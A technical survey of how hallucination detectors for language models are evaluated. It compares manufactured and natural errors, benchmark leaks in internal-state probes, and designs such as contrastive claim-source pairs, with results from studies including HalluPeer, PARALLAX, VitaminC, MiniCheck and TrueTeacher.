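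The detection scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. On the injected errors, Li and colleagues measured how often a detector's top finding named the right one of the four areas. Their system did so in 76.7% of cases, and a simpler, single-prompt detector in 72.3%. On the natural solutions, they measured F1 for deciding whether a solution contained any error. Their system scored 0.617 and the single-prompt detector 0.521. About a third of the natural solutions contain an error, so a rule that flags every solution would have an F1 of 0.50. Despite its 72.3% on injected errors, the single-prompt detector had an F1 barely better than that rule's on natural solutions.

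The same detector scored higher on both injected errors and natural solutions, but by different margins. When the team replaced the language model behind both detectors, their scores on injected errors were nearly equal, at 71.6% and 70.4%, while their F1 scores on natural solutions were still 0.598 and 0.495. In another experiment, the team ran all four of the system's specialist checks on every case, instead of only those that seemed relevant. This raised the score on injected errors from 76.7% to 78.8%, but the average F1 across the four areas on natural solutions fell slightly, from 0.512 to 0.499. A developer who used only injected errors to choose between the two versions would have run extra checks that didn't help on natural errors.

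Some teams have no natural errors to compare with. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* tests detectors on text from a travel company, whose production data contained too few errors, so the study used GPT-4o to add false or unverifiable details to correct sentences. In one example, a booking summary gives the total price and adds that this is roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. Catching such an odd remark is little evidence that a detector would catch a made-up cancellation fee, and without natural errors the study cannot measure how much scores differ between manufactured and natural errors.

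Collecting natural errors can introduce a bias too. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a test set of machine translations, uses only natural output because results from deliberately disturbed models or data might not carry over. But strong translation models rarely hallucinate, so to find enough cases, the team supplemented a random sample with translations that existing detectors had scored as suspicious. This overrepresents errors those detectors can already catch, so a later test may overstate how many natural errors they detect.

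Dale and colleagues also found large differences in detector scores within natural errors. Their test covers 18 translation directions, and its main score, a version of AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks translations by the severity of their hallucinations. The best detectors scored 0.89 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.79 for languages with little. Several detectors that did well in earlier studies did poorly here, which the team attributes to those studies testing only one language pair. Scores on two test sets can therefore differ by 0.10 even when neither set contains manufactured errors.

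### Genuine errors in peer reviews

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *HalluPeer*. Its main detector is Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on reviews for the ICLR 2024 conference, some of which contained errors inserted by a language model. *HalluPeer* tested this detector on reviews for another conference, NeurIPS 2024, using both inserted errors and the 20 genuine ones that experts found in 1,161 reviews, so the detector and the conference are the same in both tests.

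| Measure | Inserted errors | Genuine errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| False-alarm rate | About 13% | 22.1% (252 of 1,141) |
| Balanced accuracy | About 86% | 89% |
| Precision | 87% | 7% (20 of 272) |

The detector's balanced accuracy was no lower on genuine errors than on inserted ones. In an earlier test, its performance also remained stable when other language models inserted the errors. These results show that training on manufactured errors can produce a detector that finds real ones.

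Precision falls to 7% on the real reviews, mostly because genuine errors are rare. About half of the reviews in the manufactured test contain an error, compared with 1.7% of the real reviews. If the detector had kept its 85% recall and 13% false-alarm rate on the real reviews, it would have caught 17 errors and raised about 148 false alarms, for a precision of 10%. The rest of the fall comes from a higher false-alarm rate on real reviews. One possible cause is that errors were inserted only into reviews that agreed with the conference's final assessment, and these are probably tidier than average. Real reviewers also quote exaggerated claims from the papers, and the detector sometimes flags these claims as the reviewer's errors.

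A separate check makes it unlikely that many of the 252 false alarms were genuine errors that the experts overlooked. Experts examined 200 instances that a fine-tuned detector had flagged in a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 as errors. This 5.5% precision is close to the 7% in the main test.

The perfect recall is based on only 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%. It also covers only errors that two experts noticed, which may be the more obvious ones. The results for Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning offer some evidence of this, since it flagged 19 of the 20 reviews with genuine errors but only 61% of those with inserted errors.

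Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on manufactured errors raised the number of genuine errors it caught from 19 of the 20 to all 20, and reduced its false alarms from 337 to 252. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with no special training, also caught all 20, with 376 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger general model that also had only a prompt, caught 17 with 3 false alarms. Training on manufactured errors seems to have made the detector more selective, but it wasn't necessary for finding the genuine errors.

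These genuine errors were made by reviewers, not by a model doing a known task. Some resemble the edits a program might make. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another said a method minimises a quantity when it maximises it. These examples come from the reviews that the detector flagged, so they may look more like its training data than genuine errors usually do. A detector that catches them may still miss the kind of error found in RAGTruth, such as the ultrasound answer that attached the right numbers to the wrong advice.

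The detector could still be useful as a first screen for a team checking reviews. Experts would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161, and in this sample they would have missed nothing the original experts had found.

### Holding everything else constant

An auditor can isolate the effect of manufactured errors by using one set of sources and one current model. The model answers questions or writes summaries as it normally would, and people label whether the sources support each output. The auditor then inserts errors into some of the outputs labeled as supported. The same people label these edited outputs, mixed with unedited ones, without knowing which were edited. The auditor then runs the detector on all the outputs with the same prompt and threshold.

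This design holds constant the subject matter, the writer of the original answers and the labelling rule. It also lets the auditor use the same supported answers in both tests, so the false-alarm rate is identical. Any difference in balanced accuracy then comes from recall. If the detector catches 80% of the inserted errors and 60% of the natural ones, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, its balanced accuracy is 85% on the first set and 75% on the second.

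Some differences will remain. A long natural answer may contain several errors, while an edited answer usually contains one, so the auditor should compare individual sentences where possible. The mix of error types will probably differ too. To see how much of the gap comes from the mix, the auditor can measure recall for each type and weight the results by how often that type occurs among natural errors. If a gap persists within a type, the inserted errors may be more obvious, or the detector may be responding to traces of the editing. A claim-only classifier, trained and tested on each set in turn, can help distinguish these two explanations.

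An auditor also needs about 350 errors of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% recall at the usual 5% significance level. The RAGTruth part of HaluBench has 160, and *HalluPeer* has 20 genuine ones. Inserting 350 errors is easy, but to find 350 natural ones, people would have to label about 7,200 answers if the model made errors as often as the 2023 version of GPT-4 did in RAGTruth's question-answering task.

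## Auditing detectors that read a model's internal states

Some hallucination detectors use a language model's internal states instead of comparing two texts. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and the last layer turns them into a probability for each possible next token. The simplest internal-state detectors flag an answer if the model gave its tokens low probabilities. Others use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is a hallucination. Both are based on the idea that these numbers reflect the model's uncertainty even when its prose sounds confident.

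### When someone else supplies the answer

A tester can record the model's activations while it writes an answer, or supply a finished answer and have the model process it token by token, as if it were writing it. The second method is called teacher forcing, or forced decoding. It is harmless if the model wrote the answer earlier, because forced decoding then reconstructs the activations from the original writing, as *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) points out.

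The difficulty arises when the model reads text it did not write. Suppose a model that would have answered "1987" to the question about Keller's museum is given "She has run it since 1992." Its activations may reflect the conflict between 1992 and the article. They may also reflect the unexpected format, a full sentence where the model would have written one number. A probe trained on many such pairs can use either signal, and neither shows that the model was uncertain, because the model did not generate the 1992 answer.

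Activations contain information about authorship. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had models summarise 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences and trained a linear classifier to tell these summaries from human ones. With Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.99 even when the model wasn't given the article. Token probabilities worked equally well when the model was given the article, but were no better than guessing when it wasn't. Ordinary differences in style between people and models could produce these results, so they don't show that the model recognises its own work. But such differences would be enough to mislead a probe on a benchmark where people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones.

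### The PARALLAX experiments

*PARALLAX*, a study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, tests how far this problem inflates published scores. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and 6 datasets, although it tests every method on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. The study calls HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical dataset and a legal one "teacher-forced", meaning that the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Showing both answers together is a more serious leak than teacher forcing alone, and a tester could avoid it by showing one at a time. The study calls the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, "live-generated".

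Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, averages the activations over an answer at four layers and measures how they change from layer to layer. On HaluEval, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. On RAGTruth it scored 0.47, and most other methods were also near chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the field's apparent progress.

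The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is their most direct evidence, because the method and the benchmark stay the same. But the new answers have different errors, different labels and a different proportion of mistakes, and a model's own errors may be harder to detect. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from recognising text the model didn't write.

### Testing the study's own evidence

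The study's text-similarity control, which reached 0.98 on HaluEval, compares the words of a false answer with those of the reference answer. If a supported answer is itself the reference, its similarity is 1, and any differently worded false answer scores lower. Such a control would separate "1987" from "1978" perfectly, although a detector without the reference could not tell from "1978" alone that the answer is wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also flag a method as exploiting the leak if its score is within 0.05 of the control's, so on HaluEval they would flag even a perfect detector. The detector that Chundru and Biswas trained is better evidence of a leak in HaluEval, because it barely got worse on question answering when they removed the passages.

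The division between teacher-forced and live-generated data is also unreliable. About two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, and nearly all of its errors are manufactured. The text-similarity control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the study's main results, but a figure shows it scoring about 0.50 on live-generated data. The study seems to have used 0.77, because it reports that DRIFT, which scored 0.915, beat the control on HaluBench by 0.144. It reports no control score for RAGTruth. The strong HaluBench scores of DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA, both 0.91, are therefore weak evidence that these probes find natural errors.

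Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of RAGTruth's answers, so there too it was processing supplied text. But the same six models wrote both the supported and the unsupported answers, so recognising a machine's style does not reveal the label.

The reported scores are also contradictory. DRIFT appears in the main results, in a separate check of scores above 0.85, and in an experiment that trains on one dataset and tests on another. That experiment also includes cases where the training and test data come from the same dataset, and those scores should roughly match the main results.

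| Dataset | Main results | Check of high scores | Same-dataset result in the transfer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Medical questions | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | – | 0.60 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| RAGTruth | 0.47 | – | 0.44 |

The transfer experiment may have used live answers, because its score of 0.64 on HaluEval is close to the live result of 0.62. However, its table marks HaluEval as teacher-forced. Another method, which trains on deliberately corrupted answers, scores 0.54 on HaluEval in the main results and 0.97 in the check.

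The most important contradiction concerns RAGTruth. According to the text, all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 and the benchmark is unsolved. But in the main results, a method that measures how much the activations vary across ten attempts at an answer scores 0.78, so either that score or the claim in the text is wrong.

Even without this outlier, the RAGTruth test is too small to rule out a weak signal. The study kept 100 of its 500 answers for testing. With those split about 31 to 69, random guessing would score between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95% of the time.

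Two of the conclusions are still supported. A high score on HaluEval with supplied answers is weak evidence that a probe detects uncertainty, and other studies of HaluEval independently support this. Scores are also likely to be lower when the model writes its own answers, though 0.34 is not a reliable estimate of the difference. The evidence does not support the claims that internal-state detectors fail on RAGTruth and that two of them are confirmed to work by results on HaluBench.

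### Probes that read other models' answers

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, got a very different result on RAGTruth. They gave the source, question and answer to a model that had written none of the answers, and averaged its middle-layer activations over the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on these averages, using 15,090 labelled examples. They tested four such models, and the AUROC on 2,700 test answers ranged from 0.879 to 0.894.

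Some of that score comes from pooling tasks and writers with different error rates. For the best probe, the pooled score is 0.894, but the average of the three tasks' separate scores is 0.859. Answer length explains little of the rest, since the pooled score fell only slightly, to 0.881, when answers were compared with others of similar length. The probe did somewhat worse on answers by GPT-4, at 0.811, which is still far above chance.

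The amount of training data is a likely reason for the gap between the two studies. DRIFT had about 400 RAGTruth examples and described each answer with 49,164 numbers, which makes overfitting easy. Rathmayr and colleagues saw overfitting even with 15,090 examples, when a probe with no limit on its complexity was almost perfect on its training data but scored only 0.801 on the test. Too little data may not be the whole explanation, though. *PARALLAX* reports that its probes came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 examples, so a fault in its RAGTruth experiment remains possible.

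These results show that a probe can work on text its model did not write, but not that it detects uncertainty. The reading model was given the source, so the probe may have detected a mismatch between source and answer, as an ordinary grounding detector would. A detector that reads only the text, trained on the same RAGTruth data, scored 0.864, which is 0.03 below the best probe. Averaging the two detectors' outputs raised the AUROC to 0.924, which suggests that they make partly different mistakes.

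The same four models did much worse, at 0.42 to 0.73, when asked directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models were given one untuned prompt with no examples.

A probe may also work on answers from a model that was not in its training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's answers out of training, they estimated that the probe's score fell by no more than about 0.02, though all six models that wrote the answers date from 2023. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found something similar with newer models. Its probes, each trained on one model's long answers, typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when tested on another model's. In that study, another language model searched the web and labeled statements by whether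 they were true, not whether a source supported them. But the training answers were natural, and within each probe's training set one model had written both the true and the false statements.

Foreign text alone doesn't invalidate a test. A difference in authorship between the supported and unsupported classes is a greater danger. Even without that difference, a probe trained on manufactured errors may not find natural ones, as CH-Wang and colleagues showed with three tasks. For news summaries, they used human-written summaries that people had edited to add errors. For dialogue and restaurant descriptions, they kept the human-written response and changed the source until it no longer supported the response. Annotators marked the natural errors by hand in text generated by Llama-2-13B. The table gives F1 scores, including that of a random guesser tuned to score as high as possible.

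| Task | Trained and tested on manufactured errors | Trained on manufactured, tested on natural | Trained and tested on natural errors | Random guesser on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The restaurant probe was almost perfect on manufactured errors but no better than random guessing on natural ones. Nobody had edited the responses, so traces of editing can't explain the gap. The probe may have learned to detect mismatches in human prose but not in a model's, or the natural errors may have been of a different kind from the manufactured ones.

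Probes trained on natural errors transferred unevenly to manufactured ones, scoring 0.90 in dialogue, 0.94 in restaurant descriptions and only 0.17 in news summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different labelling instructions may have contributed to the low score on summaries. They also had Llama-2 models of other sizes read the 13B model's responses and found no significant difference in detection, which is further evidence that much of the signal doesn't depend on the model having written the text.

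A probe trained on natural errors can also score misleadingly well on HaluEval. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on RAGTruth. Without further training, these scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The researchers take the first result as some evidence that the probes do more than reproduce RAGTruth's labelling habits, but answer length could also explain it. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, longer answers are more often wrong, and length alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.71. A probe that learned this pattern would do well on HaluEval, where false answers also tend to be longer.

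### Leaks in answers the model wrote itself

Having the tested model write its own answers removes the difference in authorship, but the labels can still inflate a detector's score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a detector based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral-7B's answers when the labels came from word overlap, but 0.584 when they came from the judge.

Probes can also learn to detect the task type. Dubanowska and colleagues, whose task-type rule nearly matched ReDeEP on RAGTruth, trained a probe on Llama-2-7B's activations that identified data-to-text prompts with 100% accuracy. ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall, but within single tasks it scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Simple probes did better within tasks, at 0.64 to 0.69, but fell to about 0.51 to 0.54 on a different question-answering dataset.

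A detector can also use the question as a shortcut. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) studied probes that predict, before a model answers, whether it will be wrong. They gave each question to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict the failures of Llama-3-8B. The classifier received neither Llama's activations nor its answers, and sBERT is too small to store many of the facts. It still had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

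They give several reasons. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the question's subject predicts failure. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess correctly. Some questions have several correct answers but only one in the answer key. For example, Daniel Bernoulli worked in other fields besides physics, but a dataset may accept only "physics".

On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888 and the question-only classifier scored 0.826. When Seo and colleagues put different subjects in the training and test sets, the probe's score fell to 0.703 and the question-only classifier's to 0.576. They subtract the classifier's score from the probe's to estimate how much of the probe's performance comes from information about the model itself. The difference was 0.06 before the change and 0.13 after it.

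The subtraction is only a rough guide because it assumes that the two sources of information are additive, and a probe already near 0.9 has little room to improve on the baseline. Some of the probe's drop may also be the normal effect of moving to unfamiliar subjects. The falling scores are more convincing than the exact remainder. The study also deals mostly with short questions answered from memory, so its numbers don't apply directly to grounding.

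Its method does apply here, and it shows that the *PARALLAX* comparison lacks a question-only baseline. The question alone can predict the label when a model writes one answer per question, but not when the test pairs every HaluEval question with both a true and a false answer. The question-only classifier scored 0.68 on HaluEval's questions for Llama-3-8B, higher than DRIFT's 0.62 on the live answers of Llama-3.3-70B. The models and labels differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but without that baseline even DRIFT's 0.62 may contain no information about the model's internal state.

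### Comparing the probe with simpler classifiers

An auditor can address most of these problems by having the tested model write answers from a set of sources and asking people to label them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, automates the first step and saves the activations as the model writes. The auditor then trains three classifiers on the same examples:

- the probe, which sees the activations;
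- a text classifier, which sees the source, question and answer;
- a prompt-only classifier, which sees the source and question but not the answer.

If the prompt-only classifier matches the probe, the probe may only be recognising difficult questions or error-prone tasks. If the text classifier matches it, the activations add little information beyond the text, although the probe may still take less compute to run. To support a claim that the probe detects the model's own uncertainty, the auditor also needs to run the same answers through a different model and train a second probe on that model's activations. If the two probes do equally well, the signal probably comes from the text rather than the internal state of the model that wrote it.

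## Building negatives that require the source

A test can rule out claim-only shortcuts by design. Suppose every claim appears twice, once with a source that supports it and once with a source that doesn't. A rule that reads only the claims then scores exactly 50%, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The rule has the same input both times, so it gives the same verdict both times.
2. One of those verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so the rule scores 50% on every claim and therefore on the whole test.

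This holds for any classifier, however large, even one that has memorised the test claims. It also holds whichever cues the classifier uses, including length, negation, general knowledge and cues nobody has thought of. But it requires each claim to have equal numbers of supporting and non-supporting sources. If a claim appears with one supporting source and three others, a rule that always flags the claim scores 75% on it.

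The design still has two weaknesses. Someone has to write or edit the second source, and the edits may leave traces. If original sources always support the claim and edited ones never do, a classifier that recognises edited text can get every label right without using the claim. A detector may also succeed by matching words between the claim and the source.

### Crossing two claims with two sources

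In their 2019 study of FEVER, Schuster and colleagues removed the first weakness. They took a claim and its evidence from the dataset and wrote a second claim-evidence pair by hand. The new pair stated a contrary fact but kept the same relation between claim and evidence. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gave four examples.

| Claim | Evidence calls Tim Roth English | Evidence calls Tim Roth American |
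|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refuted | Supported |

Each piece of evidence also appears once with each label, so a rule that uses only the evidence scores 50% too. The team expanded 239 original pairs into 956 examples this way. Two people relabelled 285 of them and agreed with 94% of the labels.

Among detectors trained on FEVER, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER examples to 58.3% on the generated pairs, and NSMN, then the leading system, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the team started from pairs that NSMN had classified correctly and then reported accuracy on the generated ones. Without the original pair, a claim-only rule is no longer guaranteed to score 50%. If it was right about the original, it must be wrong when the same claim is paired with the new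 evidence, and it gets one of the new claim's two pairs right, so it would score one out of three on the new combinations. An auditor should score all four combinations, including the original pair.

A detector that has to use the source can still succeed by matching words. In the Tim Roth example, a program that checks whether the claim's nationality appears in the evidence gets all four labels right, but it would miss an error like the one in RAGTruth's ultrasound answer, where every number is in the source.

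### Claims that avoid the source's wording

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used Wikipedia's edit history to address word matching. They collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick some 305,000 sentences whose edits seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed a factual change in 107,056 of them. For each of these, an annotator wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports and another that only the new sentence supports, or a single claim if the edit only added or removed a fact.

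Annotators had instructions to avoid copying exact phrases and values. One revision changes the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. One claim puts sales below 5 million and the other puts them above 5 million. Neither claim contains either sales figure, so a detector has to compare the quantities.

The resulting dataset, VitaminC, has 325,724 examples from real revisions and 163,180 from synthetic ones based on FEVER. The test examples from real revisions include 17,306 supported, 9,907 refuted and 7,268 without enough information. For grounding, the last two groups both count as unsupported, for a total of 17,175, so the two classes are nearly balanced.

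Later users can break that balance by using only some of the examples. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses only real revisions that change a number, and drops examples without enough information to judge the claim. Its test set has 11,887 examples, including 5,227 pairs in which the same claim has opposite labels. If no example belongs to two pairs, 1,433 are left unpaired, and nearly all of those are true. A rule that uses only the claim could therefore score up to 56%, which is still a small leak compared with FEVER's.

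Training on VitaminC made detectors more responsive to evidence. A small model trained on FEVER changed its verdict 56% of the time when the evidence was changed to contradict its original label. With VitaminC added to the training data, it did so 86% of the time. A larger model's accuracy on claims written to fool FEVER-trained systems rose from 72.6% to 80.9%, while its accuracy on FEVER barely changed. These tests measure sensitivity and robustness, not detection of natural errors by language models. VitaminC's evidence is also only a sentence long, with a median of 26 words in the numerical subset, whereas a grounding detector often has to search a long document.

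### Removing a sentence that the claim needs

*MiniCheck* applies the same principle to documents, using two recipes. The first starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all these sentences, which gives a supported example.
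4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. The claim should now be unsupported.
5. GPT-4 checks that the other sentence of the pair, together with the claim's other facts, doesn't support the missing fact. If it does, the team discards the document.

For the claim that Keller has run the museum since 1987, the two sentences might be "Keller took over in the year the town sold its last steamer" and "The town sold its last steamer in 1987". Leaving out the second removes the year from the document, so a program that searches for numbers would catch the error. Leaving out the first keeps the year but no longer connects it to Keller, so the same program would miss the error. An auditor building such a test should include plenty of cases of the second kind.

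The other recipe starts from a document written by a person. GPT-4 summarises each third in one sentence, and GPT-3.5 splits that sentence into facts. The program then deletes the document's sentences one at a time, and a model checks which facts the remaining text still supports. It also compares each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may repeat some of the facts. The sources are more realistic than in the first recipe, although a deleted sentence can leave a noticeable gap.

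Both recipes reuse the shortened documents with smaller claims. A document that lacks support for one fact can still support a claim about another, so the deletion doesn't reveal the label. But this reuse creates a new cue. Suppose a claim has two facts, and there is one complete document and one shortened document for each fact.

| Document | Claim with fact 1 | Claim with fact 2 | Claim with both facts |
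|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Support for fact 1 removed | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Support for fact 2 removed | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A rule that flags every two-fact claim catches two of the four unsupported examples and clears four of the five supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. It beats chance because each claim appears with both labels, but not in equal numbers. Keeping one supporting and one non-supporting document for each claim would restore the guarantee that a rule based only on the claim scores 50%.

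The training data nevertheless transferred well to natural errors. The best *MiniCheck* detector averaged 74.7% on the ten human-labelled datasets with both kinds of synthetic data and 59.9% with neither. Some of this gain came from a better decision threshold. When the team tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6 (75.1% and 69.1%). The data also helped AlignScore, an existing detector trained on 4.7 million examples. Adding 14,000 synthetic examples raised its average from 70.4% to 72.7%.

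This happened even though many labels were wrong. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples and agreed with 80% of the labels from the first recipe and 78% from the second. A detector can learn from noisy labels if the mistakes aren't systematic, but good detectors would score too low on a test set with that many wrong labels. The *MiniCheck* family has since fallen behind on at least one natural test. In the RAGTruth results of *From Detection to Diagnosis*, its largest detector scored about 11 points below o4-mini, which was given only a prompt.

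### Giving both classes the same writer

Changing the source isn't always practical. A company may want to test a detector on its own product manuals, which it can't rewrite convincingly. It then has to change the claims, and the same writer should produce both the supported and unsupported ones.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each chatbot response twice, once to make it faithful to the source and once to add a hallucination. They trained a small detector on the results and tested it on 312 human-labelled responses that GPT-4 had written normally. The detector's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.762. The same model scored 0.702 when trained on HaluEval's dialogue examples and 0.625 when trained on examples from FADE, a method that alters names. The rewritten errors also had a mix of types closer to that of natural hallucinations. New names or other entities accounted for 5%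 of the chatbot's natural hallucinations, 16% of the rewritten ones, 37% of HaluEval's and 68% of FADE's.

When the team used the original responses as the faithful examples instead of the rewrites, F1 fell to 0.683. Style matching and label quality may each explain part of that difference. In a check of 100 responses, only 41% of the originals were faithful, compared with 51% of the supposedly faithful rewrites, so about half the labels in that class were still wrong after rewriting. Labels in the hallucinated class were much more accurate, with only 5% of the responses faithful. People would have to relabel this data before using it as a test.

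Supported and unsupported answers can differ in length even when the same model writes both. In PHANTOM, where one model wrote both, false answers were on average more than twice as long as true ones. An auditor can ask for several versions of each answer, keep the supported and unsupported versions closest in length, and then check that a classifier given only length performs near chance.

A careful person can make smaller changes than most prompted models. BUMP, a 2023 benchmark, uses human-written minimal pairs in which a faithful summary and an unfaithful one differ by a small edit. This keeps style and length nearly constant, but the edited words can still hint at the label. If annotators often add "not" to make a summary unfaithful, a claim-only classifier can learn to associate "not" with that label. Ruling this out requires a second source that reverses both labels, so that each summary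 is faithful to one source and unfaithful to the other.

### Taking the errors from models

Another option is to use mistakes a model makes on its own instead of specifying which ones it should make, for example by taking its lower-ranked outputs. Detectors that Goyal and Durrett trained on tenth-best paraphrases did poorly on real summaries, and on XSum they were barely above chance. The paraphrasing model reworded human-written summaries and never had to condense an article, so it couldn't make many of the mistakes that summarisers make.

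*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) generated summaries with actual summarisers and kept those in which the model gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number. In one summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, the model gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", an invented opponent, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was true but not in the article. Cao and Wang used these errors to train better summarisers. In a test set, the same selection would favour detectors that look for low probabilities and leave out errors to which the model gave a high probability.

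Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *Falsesum*, trained a model to write plausible false summaries without giving it any as examples. They removed phrases from true summaries and trained the model to put them back, using a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary. To create errors, they took the correct phrases off the list, so the model had to fill the gaps with something else from the article. For example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". In another mode, the model learned to fill the gaps with phrases that were not on the list, which produced invented details.

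These errors were harder to recognise from the claim alone. A classifier that saw only the claim scored 69% on Falsesum, compared with 82% on FactCC's training data. People wrote the true summaries and a model altered the false ones, so some leakage is unsurprising. Training on Falsesum instead of FactCC's data raised the average score on four sets of human-labelled summaries from 69.0% to 74.2%. The kind of error mattered more for training than the pairing did. Removing errors that recombined facts from the article lowered the score by 5.0 points, while removing the true–false pairs lowered it by only 1.1.

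In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) collected errors from ordinary model summaries instead of prompting a model to write them. They trained five summarisers of different sizes, ran them on news articles and used a much larger model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, to label the summaries. This produced about 1.4 million examples. Adding them to the training data of an 11-billion-parameter detector raised its AUROC on human-labelled summaries from 0.827 to 0.878, compared with 0.849 for FLAN-PaLM 540B.

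The same team compared several methods under equal conditions, using 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives average AUROCs on real summaries for the 11-billion-parameter detector, which was also trained on ordinary entailment data.

| Synthetic data added | Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles | Summaries of XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.850 |
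| FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

Falsesum helped as much as TrueTeacher on CNN/DailyMail, but on XSum it made the detector almost 10 points worse than using no synthetic data. A developer who tested only on CNN/DailyMail would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop on XSum.

The comparison somewhat favours TrueTeacher. Its articles came from CNN/DailyMail, but Gekhman and colleagues had trained its summarisers on XSum. Their summaries probably resemble those in the XSum tests, so XSum was more familiar to this detector than to the others. Still, the result is good evidence that detectors can learn from errors that models make while doing the task, even when the labels are machine-made.

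A classifier can still partly predict these labels from which model wrote the summary. The smallest model made errors in 68% of its summaries and the largest in 14%. A classifier that recognised the writing of the two smallest models and flagged all their summaries would have a balanced accuracy of 69%. A test built this way should include equal numbers of supported and unsupported summaries from each model. It should also use human labels, since FLAN-PaLM's mistakes would otherwise count as correct answers.

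Model errors also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5 detector on four datasets. Its F1 fell from 0.780 on errors by systems from around 2020 to 0.130 on a late-2023 set that included errors by GPT-4. F1 also falls when errors become rarer, so these figures exaggerate how much harder the errors became to detect. But a detector trained on the mistakes of small summarisers from 2023 may miss those of a current model, so an auditor should collect new errors from the model that the detector will monitor.

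Strong models rarely make errors, but they make more when the context is withheld, as in PsiloQA. Belikova and Rykov warn that datasets built this way overrepresent the failures caused by the altered conditions. A model that wasn't given the source can guess wrongly or add facts from memory, but it can't misread the source, so this method is unlikely to produce errors like the ultrasound one. Gains on PsiloQA should therefore count as evidence that a detector is better at catching invented content. Testing whether it catches misreadings requires answers from models that had the source.

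### Small edits and difficult errors

In their study of PHANTOM, Chen, Zhu and Wang found that smaller changes were easier to detect than larger ones. Benchmark makers often assume the opposite and ask for subtle edits. The study generated errors of nine kinds in answers about company filings and kept the 3,654 that a separate check confirmed. A prompted detector missed 5.3% of the regulatory errors, 6.8% of the wrong numbers and 17.6% of the wrong names. It missed 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the errors in PHANTOM's original style, which tended to be long additions.

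Within seven of the nine types, the detector was also more likely to miss answers that were further from the correct answer or the source. The length of the filing and the question made no measurable difference.

This result would mean little if the detector had the correct answer to compare with, because a changed number would then be easy to spot. The miss rates come from Chen, Zhu and Wang's original detector, which reached 80.2% accuracy, and they don't state whether it received the correct answer. Their improved detector, which reached 95.6%, did receive it. An auditor should repeat the test with only the question, the source and the answer being checked before relying on the pattern.

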